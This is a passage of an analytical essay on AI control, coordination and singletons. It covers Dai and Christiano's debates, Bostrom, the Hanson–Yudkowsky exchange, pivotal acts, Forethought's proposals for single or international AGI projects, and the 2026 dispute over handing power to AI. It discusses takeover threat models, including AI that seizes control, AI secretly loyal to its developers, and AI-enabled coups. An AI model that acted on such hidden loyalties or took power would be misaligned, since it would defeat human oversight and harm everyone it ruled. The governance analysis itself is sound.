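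This depends on how much earlier the philosophical hurdle comes. Suppose the world has a 50% chance of coordinating during the 50 years before the next destructive technology, with the same chance each year until it succeeds. If the hurdle comes 30 years in, the chance of coordinating in time falls to 34%, and with *P*₁ at 0.2 the value of control falls from 0.4 to 0.27. If it comes five years in, the chance is 7% and the value is about 0.05. The shorter interval is plausible because merger offers and redesigns could begin soon after AIs start running businesses.

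Dai also thought the comparison with destructive technology was wrong, because philosophical hurdles are a problem only for aligned AIs. Nearly any AI would want to prevent a disease or weapon that could wreck everything, unless it valued destruction for its own sake, so obedient and disobedient AIs could work together against it. But if the bakery's AI has to ask the baker before it merges or redesigns itself, an uncontrolled AI next door gains customers while the baker thinks. The uncontrolled AI has no reason to join a pact that makes every AI wait, so the world would have to impose the pact on it, which is harder than reaching an agreement.

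Solving control would not necessarily eliminate these AIs, since a method for controlling AI does nothing where people don't use it. But another participant in the discussion pointed out that uncontrolled AIs don't always have simple goals. An AI might have to do a long calculation to find out its goal, for instance if its designers had encrypted the goal. It would then lose time just as the bakery's AI does. This weakens Dai's objection a little, but the uncontrolled AIs with simple goals would still avoid that delay, and they are the ones the bakery has to worry about.

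### Whether philosophy can wait

Christiano had argued earlier that a controlled AI doesn't need to be good at philosophy as long as it leaves philosophical questions to people and handles its uncertainty in the meantime in a way they would endorse. He compared it to an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks a hundred times faster than the boss. Waiting for the boss's opinion may slow the employee down, but the employee can still understand that the decision belongs to the boss. Dai asked how the employee would recognise a philosophical question, especially one that nobody today regards as a question.

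One participant tested the idea with an extreme case. An AI puts a group of people in a secure box with food and housing, gathers as much power as it can while keeping the box intact, and after 100 years asks them what to do next. The people can answer some questions and put off the rest for another century. The AI never has to solve a philosophical problem itself, although everyone outside the box may die.

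Dai had several objections. If the box held only the 10,000 wisest people, everyone else would back other AIs, and this AI would start with a small share of the world's power. Rival AIs would try to get a manipulative message into the box and would need to succeed only once. The people inside might also lack the patience to go back in for another century when so much power was available to them.

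Christiano replied that guarding the box should be no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware, and that the AI could refuse to pass on any messages. Dai thought the AI would be much easier to protect, since it can copy itself, check the copies against one another and move around. Christiano answered that the people could do the same once technology allowed the AI to run them as software, so the extra danger would be temporary. He also expected the real arrangements to work much better than a box. But the AI would have to know what it means for people to stay in control of resources, and Christiano accepted that this might be too hard. That would be a failure to solve control rather than a separate philosophical problem.

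They had a similar argument about mergers. Christiano suggested that two equally powerful AIs could avoid the question of how to combine their goals by building a successor whose only task was to gain control of resources, and later tossing a coin to decide which side could use them.

Dai replied that a coin toss is much worse for some owners than for others. Suppose a household values a whole fortune at 1, half of it at 0.9 and none of it at 0. The household would much prefer a guaranteed half to a coin toss for all of it, which is worth only 0.5. Someone who wants to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible may value half the fortune at exactly 0.5, and so loses nothing by insisting on the toss. If failed talks lead to the toss, the household will accept a poor deal to avoid it.

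Christiano thought the household was already in that position. An owner who doesn't mind risk can keep making large bets until it loses everything or becomes rich enough to win a war. A law could forbid this, but a government able to enforce it could also stop dangerous coalitions from forming. That reply is reasonable, but it means the world must coordinate after all, and sooner than a destructive technology might have required.

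Christiano also said that solving control and the philosophical problems together would be at most twice as good as solving the more important of them. This is true if their benefits add up, but not if the world has to get past both hurdles. With *P*₁ at 0.2 and *q* at 0.1, solving control alone is worth 0.08. Removing the later hurdle alone is worth nothing, because the worlds that failed to coordinate never reach it. Doing both is worth 0.8, ten times as much as solving control alone.

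### What early coordination leaves undone

In the model, solving control has no value in the worlds that coordinate before AI. This is compatible with Christiano's claim that a would-be singleton must also solve AI control, because his essay is about solving control "in advance". Early coordination, like the halt that MIRI seeks, postpones the need for control but doesn't remove it.

Only coordination that people achieve without dangerous AI can postpone the need to solve control in this way. A world that depends on an AI to enforce its treaty does not count in the model as having coordinated before AI, even if its government looks the same as that of a world that did.

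The postponement also has to last long enough. The proposed agreement on superintelligence would allow for a long halt, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and other problems would need attention even if alignment proved easy. The proposal also cautions against shortening the halt by having AI do the alignment research. A more capable AI would have a better chance of solving the problem, but building it would mean taking more of the risk the halt is meant to avoid.

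To include this, let *h* be the chance that a world which coordinates early learns to control AI, or finds it can do without it, before its restraint breaks down. If there is a later hurdle, solving control in advance is worth

*P*₁(1 − *h*) + (1 − *P*₁)*q*.

Christiano's formula is the special case in which *h* is 1. With *P*₁ at 0.2 and *q* at 0.1, lowering *h* from 1 to 0.9 raises the value of solving control from 0.08 to 0.1. If the coordinated world has only an even chance of holding out, so that *h* is 0.5, the value is 0.18, and more than half of that comes from worlds that had coordinated before AI. Someone who expects treaties to be fragile therefore has more reason to solve control early than the original model suggests.

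### If control makes coordination easier or harder

In the model, the world reaches the period between the hurdles without having coordinated only if it has solved control. The right *q* is therefore the chance of coordinating *with* the help of controlled AI. An estimate from the history of arms control leaves that help out. If *q*₀ is the chance without it and *a* is the amount it adds, solving control is worth

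(1 − *P*₁)(*q*₀ + *a*).

With *P*₁ at 0.2 and *q*₀ at 0.1, setting *a* to 0.4 raises the value from 0.08 to 0.4. Different views of how much controlled AI would help could therefore explain the whole gap between the table's two rows.

If researchers solve control early enough, weaker AI that obeys its operators might also help the world coordinate before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose this raises *P*₁ from 0.2 to 0.3 and *q* is 0.5. The chance of getting past both hurdles is then 0.65, compared with 0.2 if control is never solved. Solving control therefore adds 0.45 to that chance, instead of the 0.4 it would add without the help with coordination.

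Solving control could also do harm, because a government that hears of the solution may conclude that it no longer needs a treaty. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns against treating alignment as a complete technical solution to the risks of AI, and argues that it should complement political and institutional measures, not replace them. If complacency cut *P*₁ from 0.2 to 0.1 and left *q* at 0.05, the chance of getting past both hurdles would be about 0.15, lower than the 0.2 the world would have had without solving control. This result requires both a large loss of urgency before AI arrives and a later hurdle that the world is very unlikely to be ready for.

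Research that fails to solve control might raise *P*₁ instead. Christiano thought convincing evidence that the problem is hard would help persuade AI researchers to coordinate. Dai doubted this, because a proof that one kind of AI is hard to control covers only a tiny part of the possible designs, and developers would assume some other design was safe. Christiano replied that showing a particular line of research was dangerous would be enough, because the people pursuing it could then switch to another, or carry on and accept that the world needed some other protection.

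## Whether work on AI should help to bring about a singleton

Christiano thought that helping a singleton to form was a separate problem from AI control, and he doubted that AI researchers should spend their time on it. People who do no technical research also have to decide whether to help a singleton form. A lawyer could spend ten years drafting either the charter of a single worldwide AI project or antitrust rules that would prevent one.

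### Bostrom's reasons for and against

Bostrom lists several disasters that a good singleton could prevent but many independent powers might not. The most familiar are arms races, which waste money even if nobody fights, and future weapons could cause human extinction.

Settling space could become a race as well. Colonists who put all their resources into speed would claim the next star system before those who kept some to live on. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, this competition uses up the resources of space. A singleton could prevent that by deciding who may settle where.

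Bostrom also worries about extreme inequality. One state, elite or individual might gain a decisive lead and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. The winner might then become a singleton, so this risk is an argument for creating a fairer singleton first, while other parties still have bargaining power.

His last example is evolution, in which competition does not always favour what people value. Suppose AI workers that never enjoy anything can do a job slightly more cheaply than those that enjoy some things. Companies that used the joyless workers would grow, and eventually there might be few others. A singleton could tax or ban the joyless kind, and nobody could gain by moving abroad.

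The main argument against a singleton is that it may be a bad one, with no better-run neighbours to correct it or set an example. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it for this reason, though they would last only as long as the agency at the top allowed. He also mentions the burden of another layer of bureaucracy, and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while others can still resist. Trying to prevent a singleton could also be dangerous.

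Bostrom believes that a singleton will probably form, partly because people have organised themselves into larger and larger units over history, from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. Surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make central rule easier, although encryption could make it harder. A catastrophe might also increase support for a singleton, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. The historical trend is not overwhelming evidence, since the United Nations grew from 51 members to 193 largely because empires broke up, and it still cannot overrule a great power.

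Even if Bostrom is right, the likelihood of a singleton is not a reason to help one form. Let *p* be the chance that a singleton forms, *g* the chance that it is good if it does, and *m* the value of a multipolar world, on a scale where a good singleton is worth 1 and a bad one 0. The expected value of the future is then

*pg* + (1 − *p*)*m*.

Suppose *p* is 0.7, *g* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.4. Making a singleton one percentage point more likely adds 0.001, whereas making it one point more likely to be good adds 0.007. If *m* is 0.6 instead, making a singleton more likely does harm, but making it one point more likely to be good still adds 0.007. The more likely someone thinks a singleton is, the more reason they have to work on what kind it will be.

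### A debate about taking over the world

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about singletons in a series of blog posts. Yudkowsky put the formula's *m* close to zero. He expected that many powers able to attack one another would waste vast resources on defence and on racing each other through space. He also pointed out that any world that has abolished slavery must be able to stop people from using their computers for certain things. Otherwise a sadist could keep a huge population of captive minds in a private star system and defend it against rescuers.

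In the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK*, a reader thought that a hundred neighbours with powerful lasers could make the sadist stop. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what was happening inside. Another participant noted that a shared moral code with the means to defend it was itself a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and the reader answered that people must then be living in one already. Yudkowsky wanted the future to have certain stable properties everywhere, but he did not insist on a central ruler. A constitution that gave final authority to a majority of uploaded human minds might have satisfied him.

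Hanson worried more about what people might do to create a singleton than about the singleton itself. He thought people might well want one if they could choose the kind. But he warned against treating a new technology as a total war, in which each side expects the other to accept nothing short of complete victory and puts everything into winning. Such a war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. If a project says that its AI will take over the world, other people will take this as a declaration of war. Hanson compared the project to someone who shows that they intend to step on an ant but greatly underestimates the ant's ability to respond.

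Yudkowsky answered that fear creates such a contest only with some technologies. If progress is smooth enough, nobody pulls far ahead even when everyone keeps their discoveries secret. If it is steeper, a secretive leader could dominate, but sharing discoveries would prevent this. If there are cliffs, a single further discovery can give its owner the option of ruling the world, however much everyone shared beforehand. He thought AI had cliffs. An AI that cared nothing for people and reached a cliff first might gain 10 units of whatever it wanted by trading and 1,000 by taking over, and Yudkowsky did not doubt that it would take over.

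Hanson agreed that people should try to be first with a friendly AI if nobody could stop others from trying and an AI could go from far below human ability to far above it in less than a week. He said he might well join them, but he found such a rapid change very hard to believe. AI has since improved quickly, but ChinaTalk puts the American lead over China at only six or seven months. That looks more like the steep case, where Hanson's warning about fear applies, than a cliff. There could still be a cliff if AI takes over AI research.

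Another reader of the 2008 posts feared absolute power in anyone's hands, citing Lord Acton's saying that it corrupts absolutely. Yudkowsky replied that Acton was talking about humans, and that an AI need not have the same weakness. This may be true of an AI that rules by itself, but people who rule through AI would be as corruptible as ever. One participant gave a better reason for wanting a singleton. People are unsure what is right, and a singleton can dissolve itself if it turns out to be a mistake, while nobody can call back colonists spreading through space. But the singleton's leaders would have to be willing to give up power.

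### The case for a pivotal act

By 2022, Yudkowsky thought that somebody would have to stop everyone else from building unsafe AI. He made the argument in an essay, *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI also publishes:

1. People cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to.
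2. Building a weak and safe AI does not help, because it will not stop another developer from building a dangerous one.
3. While few developers have AGI, one of them must therefore use an aligned one to prevent the rest from destroying the world.
4. An AI that can do this is powerful enough to kill everyone, so its developers have to align it correctly the first time they run it at that level.

The task in step 3 is the pivotal act. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying every GPU, the chips that developers train AI on. He does not recommend this, and says a real pivotal act would take slightly less power. He thinks no weak AI could perform one, because if the task were that easy, people could do it now without AI.

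Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could carry out the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he considers it nearly certain that everyone will die otherwise.

Destroying the chips once would probably not be enough. Factories could replace them, so whoever had destroyed them would have to be ready to do it again. A successful actor would therefore gain a lasting monopoly on dangerous technology, much like Christiano's singleton-lite.

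The weakest step in the argument is from "somebody must stop unsafe AI" to "the first developer with an aligned AGI must do it". Yudkowsky replies that an agreement among powerful actors would only delay unsafe AI unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide. But the international halt that MIRI seeks would, if it lasted, serve the purpose of a pivotal act without requiring an AGI.

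### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows it. He denies that developers should therefore plan to shut down their rivals by force, meaning by hacking them, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running AI-written campaigns to have them closed, or threatening to do any of these.

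Such a plan does harm long before anyone has the AI to carry it out, because a company has to hire people who will accept it. These employees will distrust other institutions, which will then avoid working with the company. They will also start to distrust one another as the company grows and its staff changes. Once they have a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor can stop them or prepare a defence.

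People who leave will also take the plan to other companies. Developers who learn that a rival means to destroy their hardware may fear for their own safety, and will hurry to build the AI first. In terms of the race model, the plan raises enmity, which makes every team skimp on safety.

Critch thinks supporters of pivotal acts wrongly assume that the developer has to do everything. A company on its way to AGI will build other surprising things first. It can show them to influential outsiders who did not think they were possible, and those outsiders can help regulate AI. Critch wants humanity to have the means of shutting down a runaway AI, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan and build them.

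In his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch imagines an "AI immune system" made of much more secure networks and many such pulse devices. One company could impose it on the world, or several states and companies could each build a part of it. Critch grants that the shared approach would be very hard to coordinate, but thinks it would frighten people less and change the world one piece at a time.

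Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the example of destroying GPUs to be open about how frightening such measures are, and he thought Critch's version seemed gentler only because it was vague. Both men were describing something close to a singleton-lite. Critch's would have many founders, who could check one another while they built it, but it might need as much power over anyone who stayed outside.

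Other readers doubted that outsiders would help. A developer who says this is a job for the United Nations achieves nothing if the United Nations isn't interested. In the LessWrong discussion of Critch's essay, one critic accepted that a plan for a pivotal act causes problems, but thought people should ask whether it is still more likely to work than the alternative. The critic thought a single actor was far more likely to succeed than a coalition, and pointed out that governments had failed to ban even gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

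Some readers asked why a safe AI could not protect people without attacking anyone's chips. It might produce vaccines quickly, or deter attackers by threatening to retaliate. One of these readers conceded that a careful project could fall behind careless ones before it could protect anyone.

Events in 2026 give Critch's view some support. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September company leaders were also asking governments and rivals for restraint across the field. So developers can turn to outsiders for help, as Critch hoped, but these requests do not themselves slow AI down.

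### One Western project or several

Some proposals would concentrate AI development in fewer hands without anyone attacking a rival. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether the United States and its allies should merge their AGI projects into one. China could still compete, so the merged project would not be a singleton, but it could become one if it gained a decisive lead.

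A merger would end the race among Western companies, though the benefit might be smaller than it seems. Teams inside the merged project could still race one another, and regulation could slow separate companies down without a merger. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in one another's AI and publish safety research to appear responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would give the project more time to pause when its AI became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The American project might also become slow and bureaucratic. If the US government had created it to beat China, politicians might find it hard to pause at the crucial moment, however long the lead.

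It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target, so spies might attack it earlier and with more resources. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more to keep AI from small groups than from China, which has the skill and motive to break into a well-defended project.

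They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best AI to attract customers, whereas a monopoly could keep it for itself. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing, and the merged project would work more closely with the government, partly because there is only one president for AI companies to deal with. Congress could require the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models. But the government could reverse that policy, and a project without competitors wouldn't need to sell its models to survive.

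Hadshar and Davidson conclude that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good. They guess that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if separate companies are impossible to secure or regulate, if China is unable to speed up much, or if somebody designs a single project that its leaders could not abuse. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at less than 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates, and they have not modelled how that risk compares with the others.

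That last figure explains much of their disagreement with Yudkowsky. Suppose a permanent dictatorship is half as bad as extinction. If the risk of extinction is 10%, a project that eliminated it would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of dictatorship by less than 20 percentage points. If the risk of extinction is 90%, a project that halved it would be worthwhile even if humanity always ended up under a dictatorship when it survived. People who agree about how much power a single project would have can therefore still disagree about whether to create it.

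Hadshar and Davidson do not think a merger is inevitable. Training costs may rise until only a few projects can afford them, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can still make a profit. A government that feared a decisive lead could make the leader sell cheap access to nearly its best models, or sell rivals the models it had trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one.

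They would rather improve whichever arrangement comes about than push for a merger, because they think the difference between a good single project and a bad one is generally bigger than the difference between having one project and having several. They recommend better security and ways of detecting AI with hidden loyalties, which would help in either case.

### An international project

If the danger of a single project is that one government controls it, several governments could share control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Its founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier AI training outside the project and contract the project's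 work to one or more existing companies.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it would need at least five other founders to pass one, and any four of the other founders could block it.

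The proposal adds physical safeguards meant to stop the majority from ignoring votes. Half the datacenters would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that shuts the datacenters down. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt its AI models and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

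These safeguards are a partial answer to Hadshar and Davidson, who asked what would make a powerful project keep to its own rules. Japan could shut the datacenters down if Washington tried to seize them. But the switches work only while the AI is under control and runs in those datacenters. They would not stop an American government that had secretly copied the AI, or an AI that had copied itself elsewhere.

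Other countries could join by investing. A country that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to the AI and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. China could join but would not be a founder, because the proposal assumes that the United States would not accept it as one. Taiwan would also not be a founder, so that China could join more easily. The members would have to replace the arrangement within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came first.

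The proposal's author tentatively considers an international project the best feasible way to govern the move to superintelligence. It would be less likely to lead to a dictatorship than a project run by the United States alone. Compared with regulated companies, it would reduce racing, but it would also concentrate power and might hold back innovation. A project run by the United Nations would be more legitimate, but the author thinks it would be less feasible and more likely to stall in the Security Council.

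The author's main doubts about such an arrangement are that it would be very unusual, that bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions, and that regulated companies might concentrate power less. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this work as unfinished research that Forethought does not plan to pursue further.

The series also contains proposals that need less agreement. Countries could limit only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI's ability to do AI research, while encouraging AI that helps with forecasting or ethical deliberation. They could also agree in advance on a level of capability at which the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other nations to draft treaties. A month is very little time to draft treaties, and according to the series, enforcement might not work. But these measures would not require countries to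 put all frontier AI under one organisation before they knew whether they could trust it.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Even a perfectly obedient AI could make a singleton more dangerous, because it could replace all the people rulers have always needed to carry out their orders. A president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to keep the government running, and workers to keep the power on. Some of them may refuse, and a president who expects them to refuse may not try.

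Davidson and Hadshar examined this danger with Lukas Finnveden in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey them personally. A developer could sell the army AI that is secretly loyal to the developer's leaders, and that AI could pass the loyalty on to any successors it helps to design. Or a few people at the leading project could keep its best AI for themselves and use an enormous number of copies to plan a coup better than any human staff could.

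Better control makes all these plans more likely to work. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Hanson quoted in 2008, argued that if people could control computer copies of human minds well enough to keep their own wealth in an economy full of them, someone could also use the copies to impose a singleton.

Control research can also help to prevent coups. A method for detecting whether an AI is deceiving its operator may also reveal whether it is secretly loyal to somebody else. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to look for such loyalties, train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and give several independent parties access to the most powerful systems. A border AI trained this way would normally obey the minister but would refuse an order to arrest parliament. The state would be treating the law as the AI's operator, and the minister could give orders only within the law.

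This protection is easier to set up before a singleton exists. Several developers can inspect one another's AI, and a government can buy from more than one of them. In a singleton, its leaders could order engineers to retrain every AI that refuses, and nobody outside could object. If the leaders also controlled the courts, they could change the law that the AI obeys.

A human dictator eventually dies, and the successor may be milder or weaker. Bostrom suggested that surveillance and other security technologies might let a singleton prevent internal challenges forever. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values unchanged, and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions of years or more. Digital copies need not age, and a system that compares many copies can correct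 errors in any one of them. Such institutions could enforce a dictator's personal wishes long after death, or protect free elections in a democracy.

Whether lock-in is bad depends on what people lock in, and many would make some rules permanent, such as a ban on slavery. But someone who locked in the best opinions of 1700 would have preserved some terrible ones. This is a reason to keep early arrangements temporary, as the Intelsat proposal does.

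People who work on AI control therefore have reason to care who will use their results. If a method works equally well for a thousand companies and for one general, publishing it may do more good than giving it to a project that hopes to rule. Uncontrolled AI is still not preferable, because an AI that obeys nobody could take over by itself.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, company leaders argued about whether people should stay in charge at all. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei had reached a consensus that humans will and should safely hand authority over to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this, and a spokesperson said that Amodei had always supported human supervision and that the company trains Claude to preserve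 human control.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written a few days earlier that "we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that month that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over their future would be "a terrible sales pitch". But Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* quotes Wang as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

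NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces at length a post in which Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared government by AI to autocracy. Autocrats have claimed for thousands of years that they decide faster and better than democracies. Amodei doubts this, but thinks people should not give up self-determination even if it is true, and that the same argument applies equally to rule by AI. He also opposes AI companies seizing power, whether for themselves or to give it to an AI.

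His critics could point to two earlier remarks. The Straits Times reports that he told *The New York Times* in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, and that in late 2024 he predicted AI systems would be the leaders and order humans around. He did not address these remarks directly, but he did distinguish an AI that governs from one that does a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a drug. That distinction explains the first remark fairly well. The second was a prediction, and he could have made it without wanting it to come true.

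However, AIs may end up governing by doing jobs. An AI that drives ambulances is only doing a job, but AIs that decide which patients get a bed, which companies get a loan and which reports reach the prime minister may together govern a country, even though nobody decided that they should. Amodei acknowledged a similar problem with AI research. He wrote that people may want limits on AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models entirely by itself.

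All three men rejected rule by AI, but this leaves open how many people should hold power over it. Wang's objection to a handover would not apply to a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI, since a human would still be in charge. Amodei's argument rules out the dictator as well. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he thinks no single decision-maker should settle how much AI may do on its own, and that governments, companies, society and individuals should each decide some of it.

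Axios reports that in July Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had proposed another protection, "personal superintelligence" for everyone, to keep a handful of companies and governments from controlling the future. Widely available AI would make it harder for anyone to rule alone, but it could also let many people build something catastrophic sooner. The day before, Amodei had called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips, which would reduce that danger by leaving the most powerful AI in fewer hands.
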